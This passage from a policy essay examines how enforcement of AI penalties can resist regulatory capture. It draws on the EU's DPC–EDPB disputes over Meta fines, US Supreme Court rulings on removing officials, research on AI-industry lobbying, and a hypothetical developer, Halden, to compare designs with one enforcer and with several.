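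*Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (Martimort, 1999) models two regulators, one of which acts before the other. Compared with a single regulator, the two reduce the profit that a company makes from knowing more than its regulators do, but they also make the economy less efficient. In a penalty case, the most likely waste is two sets of officials asking Halden for the same logs in different formats.

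These models apply to only some ways of dividing a penalty case. An enforcement committee or separate tribunal takes over a later stage of the case but sees only the evidence that the investigators send it. If an investigator hides the testers' logs, the tribunal has nothing to decide. To get the benefit that Laffont and Martimort describe, a legislature needs a second body that can gather evidence itself, or at least overrule the first.

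### Ireland and the other privacy regulators

The European Data Protection Board, on which all the national privacy regulators sit, is a second body of this kind. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, one country's regulator leads on each company that operates across borders, normally the regulator where the company has its European headquarters. For Meta, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). The lead regulator investigates and drafts a decision, and the other countries' regulators can object to the draft. If they can't agree, the Board makes a binding decision.

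The Board has repeatedly pushed the DPC towards larger fines.

| Meta service and year | DPC's draft | Fine after the Board's decision |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, 2021 | A lower fine | €225 million |
| Facebook, January 2023 | €36 million | €210 million |
| Instagram, January 2023 | €23 million | €180 million |
| Facebook, May 2023 | No fine | €1.2 billion |

In its *Decision concerning WhatsApp Ireland Ltd*, the Data Protection Commission acknowledges that the European Data Protection Board gave it a "clear instruction" to reassess and increase the fine. The figures for January 2023 come from the Irish Examiner's *Data Protection Commission fines Facebook-parent company Meta €390m*. The largest fine, for sending Europeans' data to the United States, also resulted from a binding decision, according to the Board.

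In 2022 the DPC was investigating how Instagram had exposed children's email addresses and phone numbers. Other regulators objected both to the fine and to the DPC's view of the law, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Record fine for Instagram following EDPB intervention*. The DPC's draft decision had not found that Meta used the children's data unlawfully, but the Board concluded that it had (CNIL's *Record fine for Instagram following EDPB's intervention* (2022)). The DPC then fined Meta €405 million.

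Critics often accuse Ireland of going easy on the American technology companies that employ many people and pay a lot of tax there. The DPC's drafts fit that accusation, but they also fit an honest disagreement. The DPC thought that Facebook and Instagram could rely on their contracts with users as a legal basis for personalised advertising. The Board rejected that view, and the fines of January 2023 rose partly because it had found an additional breach. Capture is hard to prove, so it is a big advantage that the other regulators could correct the drafts without having to work out whether the DPC was captured or merely mistaken.

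The Board couldn't do much about delay. The privacy group noyb filed the complaints behind the January 2023 fines on the day the GDPR took effect, and the DPC took more than four and a half years to decide them. The other regulators can object only to a draft decision, so their power to object does little when the lead regulator works slowly or never opens a case.

The DPC also resisted when the Board told it to do more than change a decision. It raised the Facebook and Instagram fines but said it would challenge parts of the Board's ruling in court (The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission increases Meta fines to €390m after European ruling*, 2023). In a related case that month, it fined WhatsApp €5.5 million but refused to carry out the Board's additional orders (IAPP's *EDPB releases WhatsApp decision*, 2023). In January 2025, the EU's General Court rejected the DPC's challenges to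 three Board decisions and confirmed that the Board can give a lead regulator binding instructions (The Brussels Times' *Personal data*). By then the two sides had argued for two years about whether the DPC had to investigate further.

The AI Act avoids the problem of a lenient home regulator by giving the Commission exclusive power over general-purpose models, but this leaves no other regulator able to overrule it. Suppose the right fine for the developer Halden is €200 million and the Commission, under pressure from a member state, settles on €20 million. The General Court can raise the fine, but only if someone challenges the decision, and Halden has no reason to do so. The low fine would therefore probably stand, although Halden could have challenged one that was too high.

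The member states' AI Board could fill some of this gap if legislators let a large majority of its members require the Commission to open a case, or to publish its reasons for closing one. Some member states would want to protect a national champion, but a majority rule would stop one country from blocking a case alone.

### Who can dismiss the deciders in Washington

In the United States, the main worry about government capture is now the president's power to dismiss officials. The law on this began with William Humphrey, a former Republican congressman who joined the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1925. Humphrey looked a lot like a captured regulator. As Justice Neil Gorsuch recounted in a concurring opinion in *Slaughter*, he had close ties to lumber companies that had recently suffered bad publicity from an FTC investigation. President Franklin Roosevelt later fired him for political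 reasons, and in 1935 the Supreme Court held that a president could dismiss FTC commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. That rule kept presidents from controlling commissioners, including those with industry ties like Humphrey's.

In 1935 the Supreme Court upheld limits on the president's power to fire FTC commissioners, and that decision stood for 91 years. In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He didn't accuse them of misconduct, and said only that keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled for the president by six votes to three and overruled the 1935 decision. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the FTC uses executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues, so the people who do these things must answer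 to the president, who can dismiss them at will.

Gorsuch agreed but was uneasy about the result. Agencies can still judge disputes in-house, he wrote, "but now the house is white". A company out of favour might survive an FCC investigation and then face a hostile FTC rule or a workplace safety case, all under officials whom the same president can dismiss. He also described how, after a late-night host's remarks in 2025, the FCC's chairman warned of more work for the agency if broadcasters didn't act. A threat like that may never become a case, so there may be no decision for a court to review.

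The ruling directly covers only the FTC, but dozens of other agencies have similar removal protections, which now look doubtful, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). If an AI commission enforces the law, Congress probably can't stop the president from firing its members at will. If such a commission heard Halden's appeal, a president who wanted a particular outcome could fire the members likely to vote against it and, with the Senate's consent, appoint others.

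The Court didn't decide whether Congress can still protect administrative law judges, the more junior officials who hear these cases first. Even if it can, the commissioners can usually overturn a judge's decision, so protecting the judges gives companies only limited security. The judge's written reasons would at least make political interference easier to spot.

A separate tribunal that only decides cases has a better chance of staying independent. The majority left open whether Congress can protect the judges of specialist courts such as the Tax Court, which sit outside the ordinary judiciary. But it also described the FTC's in-house decisions as executive, and an opponent could say the same about an AI tribunal's decisions. Justice Sonia Sotomayor asked in her dissent how courts should treat bodies that mostly decide cases but also do other work, and the majority didn't answer. A legislature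 that wants to try this design should therefore limit the tribunal to deciding cases.

### The exception for the Federal Reserve

On the same day, the Court protected Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Trump had tried to fire her in August 2025 over an allegation that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. The law lets a president remove a governor only "for cause". No president had fired one in the bank's 111-year history, according to the US Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026).

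The Court held, by five votes to four, that this protection is constitutional and that Cook was entitled to notice of the accusation and a chance to answer it. She could stay in office while the lawsuit continued. The justices didn't decide whether the accusation was true or serious enough to justify firing her.

Roberts relied on the Federal Reserve's history. It follows in the tradition of two early national banks that presidents didn't control, the first of which Congress created in 1791. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the Federal Reserve as the only exception so far, and suggests that the Court may look for similar precedents from the country's early years in future cases. An AI regulator would struggle to find one. Its supporters could argue that political control of a powerful technology is as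 dangerous as political control of money, but that policy argument would not answer the Court's question about history.

The *Cook* ruling is more useful to legislatures that can still protect their regulators, such as those in American states and European countries. A president or governor who can't fire an official for disagreeing may look for an accusation that would justify the firing. If the law requires only "cause", the official is left to argue about what that means after losing the job. Listing the grounds for dismissal and requiring a hearing beforehand is safer.

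Congress could limit a president's influence over a commission in other ways. The Congressional Research Service mentions requiring a minimum number of members for any decision, or a supermajority that would need a vote from the minority party. These rules would make it harder to fine Halden for political reasons. But a president could fire the minority members, as happened at the FTC, which had only two commissioners left by the time of the ruling. A commission with too few members couldn't fine anyone, so a president could protect a developer by leaving seats empty. In workplace safety, seats have already gone unfilled through neglect.

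### Courts can't make anyone sue

Federal judges are much harder to pressure, because they have life tenure and a president can't dismiss them. So in the United States, leaving penalties to a court is the only design that reliably protects decisions about penalties from the president. If an attorney general sued Halden on a flimsy accusation, a judge could throw the case out.

But the judge can't do anything about a case that nobody brings. The US attorney general serves at the president's pleasure, and Roberts wrote in *Slaughter* that the discretion to sue "lies at the very core of executive authority". Under the FRONTIER Act, a president who wanted to help Halden could tell the attorney general not to sue the company, and no court could order otherwise. The president could also order a weak suit against one of Halden's competitors. The competitor would probably win, but only after paying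 its lawyers and facing months of bad headlines.

State attorneys general can also make decisions for political reasons, though usually different ones. Voters elect them in most states, and many later run for governor, which gives them a reason to bring popular cases and look for donors. California's attorney general faces a further problem because several of the largest developers are based in the state and contribute to its tax revenue. But a president's allies and a state's voters will often want different things, so the two officials are unlikely to drop the same case for the same bad reason.

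### How AI companies try to influence policy

There is much more evidence about how AI companies influence rules than about how they influence penalty cases. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 groups or individuals with expertise in AI policy in January and February 2024. Most worked in American government, universities or advocacy groups, and none worked for a company developing general-purpose models. The researchers defined regulatory capture as a result that harms the public interest and is caused by industry influence, so persuading officials to adopt a better rule doesn't count as capture.

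| Channel of influence | Interviews that mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 of 17 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Managing the information that officials receive | 9 |
| The status of companies and their leaders | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Most interviewees expected capture to produce rules that were too weak, or no rules at all. They said much less about enforcement. Most didn't think companies had already captured American policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about how much influence the companies had. According to a count cited by Wei and colleagues, the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and industry hired 85% of them.

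More recent papers disagree about how serious the threat of capture is. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes AI companies' influence over regulation as a growing threat to the rule of law. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) finds less to worry about in one channel, public comments. It counts the evidence cited in 2,664 comments on 40 American government proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups did, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. The paper concludes that there is little sign of companies using public comments alone to overwhelm officials with technical information.

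That is reassuring about rulemaking, where anyone can read and answer a company's comment, but it is weak evidence about penalty cases. When the AI Office holds a compliance dialogue with a developer, critics can't see the developer's arguments or point out mistakes in them. If companies do influence cases, they are more likely to do so in these private meetings than in a public docket.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is easier in frontier AI because the field changes rapidly, companies know more than their regulators, and resources are concentrated in a few firms. It adds that officials who know they lack expertise ask for help from the companies that have it. A restaurant regulator deals with thousands of owners and hardly depends on any of them, but an AI regulator might deal with the same five or ten companies for years, and a quarrel with one could make much of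 its work harder.

An evaluator who can test a frontier model for the government could probably earn several times as much at a developer. Because there are few developers, evaluators might hesitate to accuse a likely future employer. Wei and colleagues include job moves in their list of mechanisms of capture, although the interviewees in 2024 didn't put them among the six most common channels. A ban on working for a developer for a year or two after leaving the agency would help, but it would also discourage good candidates. Paying evaluators during the ban would make it easier to accept.

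Outside experts don't solve the problem of capture. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), a large majority of academic computer scientists have at some point taken money from big technology companies or worked for them. A tribunal's technical members would come from the same group, but the tribunal can publish their interests, and both sides can object to a member. Outsiders have a harder time objecting to an evaluator who isn't named in the file.

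A regulator may also depend on companies for access. If Halden voluntarily lets government evaluators test its models before release, the agency may be reluctant to fine Halden and lose that access. The Commission has less reason to worry about this because it can demand access by law. A US attorney general under the FRONTIER Act would have no such general power before suing, and would have to rely more on companies' goodwill. Compulsory access therefore protects against capture as well as speeding up investigations.

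### Several enforcers at once

Each later stage gives a company another chance to stop a sound case, so the best protection against a dropped case is to let someone else bring it. The table extends the earlier example, still assuming that each agency or tribunal has a 10% chance of giving in to pressure, but that a court has a 1% chance.

| Design | Chance that a sound case fails | Chance of a penalty in a baseless case |
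|---|---|---|
| One agency does everything | 10% | 10% |
| One agency and a separate tribunal | 19% | 1% |
| One agency and a court | 10.9% | 0.1% |
| Two agencies that can each sue, and a court | 2% | 0.2% |

Two enforcers and a court do well in both columns because either enforcer can pursue a case the other has dropped, and an enforcer with a baseless case still has to convince a judge. The percentages are invented. If agencies and tribunals each have a 10% chance of giving in, the ranking in each column holds as long as the court's chance is below 5% and the two enforcers give in independently of each other.

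Two federal agencies whose heads the president can fire at will may behave like one agency when the president cares about the result, so the second enforcer has to answer to someone else, as a state attorney general does. A foreign regulator can also be the second enforcer. If Halden sells the same model in Europe and America, a decision in Washington to drop the case doesn't stop the European Commission from pursuing it. The Commission's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 show that it is willing to question American companies about incidents in the United States.

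The backup enforcer also needs protection from interference by the first. Under the FRONTIER Act, a federal suit would pause a state's case, so a federal official friendly to the developer could file a suit and settle it cheaply. Congress could prevent this by letting the state object to the settlement before a judge. Ireland's experience suggests that the law should spell out such powers in detail, since the DPC and the Board needed a court ruling on the extent of the Board's powers.

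More enforcers also mean more trouble for innocent developers. In the example, having two agencies that can sue raises the chance that at least one brings a baseless case from 10% to 19%, and even a winning defence costs money. Halden might also face two penalties for the same false report. A court could deduct the first penalty from the second, and the enforcers could agree on one set of tests so that Halden doesn't have to open its servers twice.

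Sharing tests brings back the danger that one official controls all the evidence. If federal evaluators ran the cyberattack tests and gave the state only a summary, a state attorney general could miss whatever the evaluators had left out. The state would need the full logs and someone on its staff who could read them.
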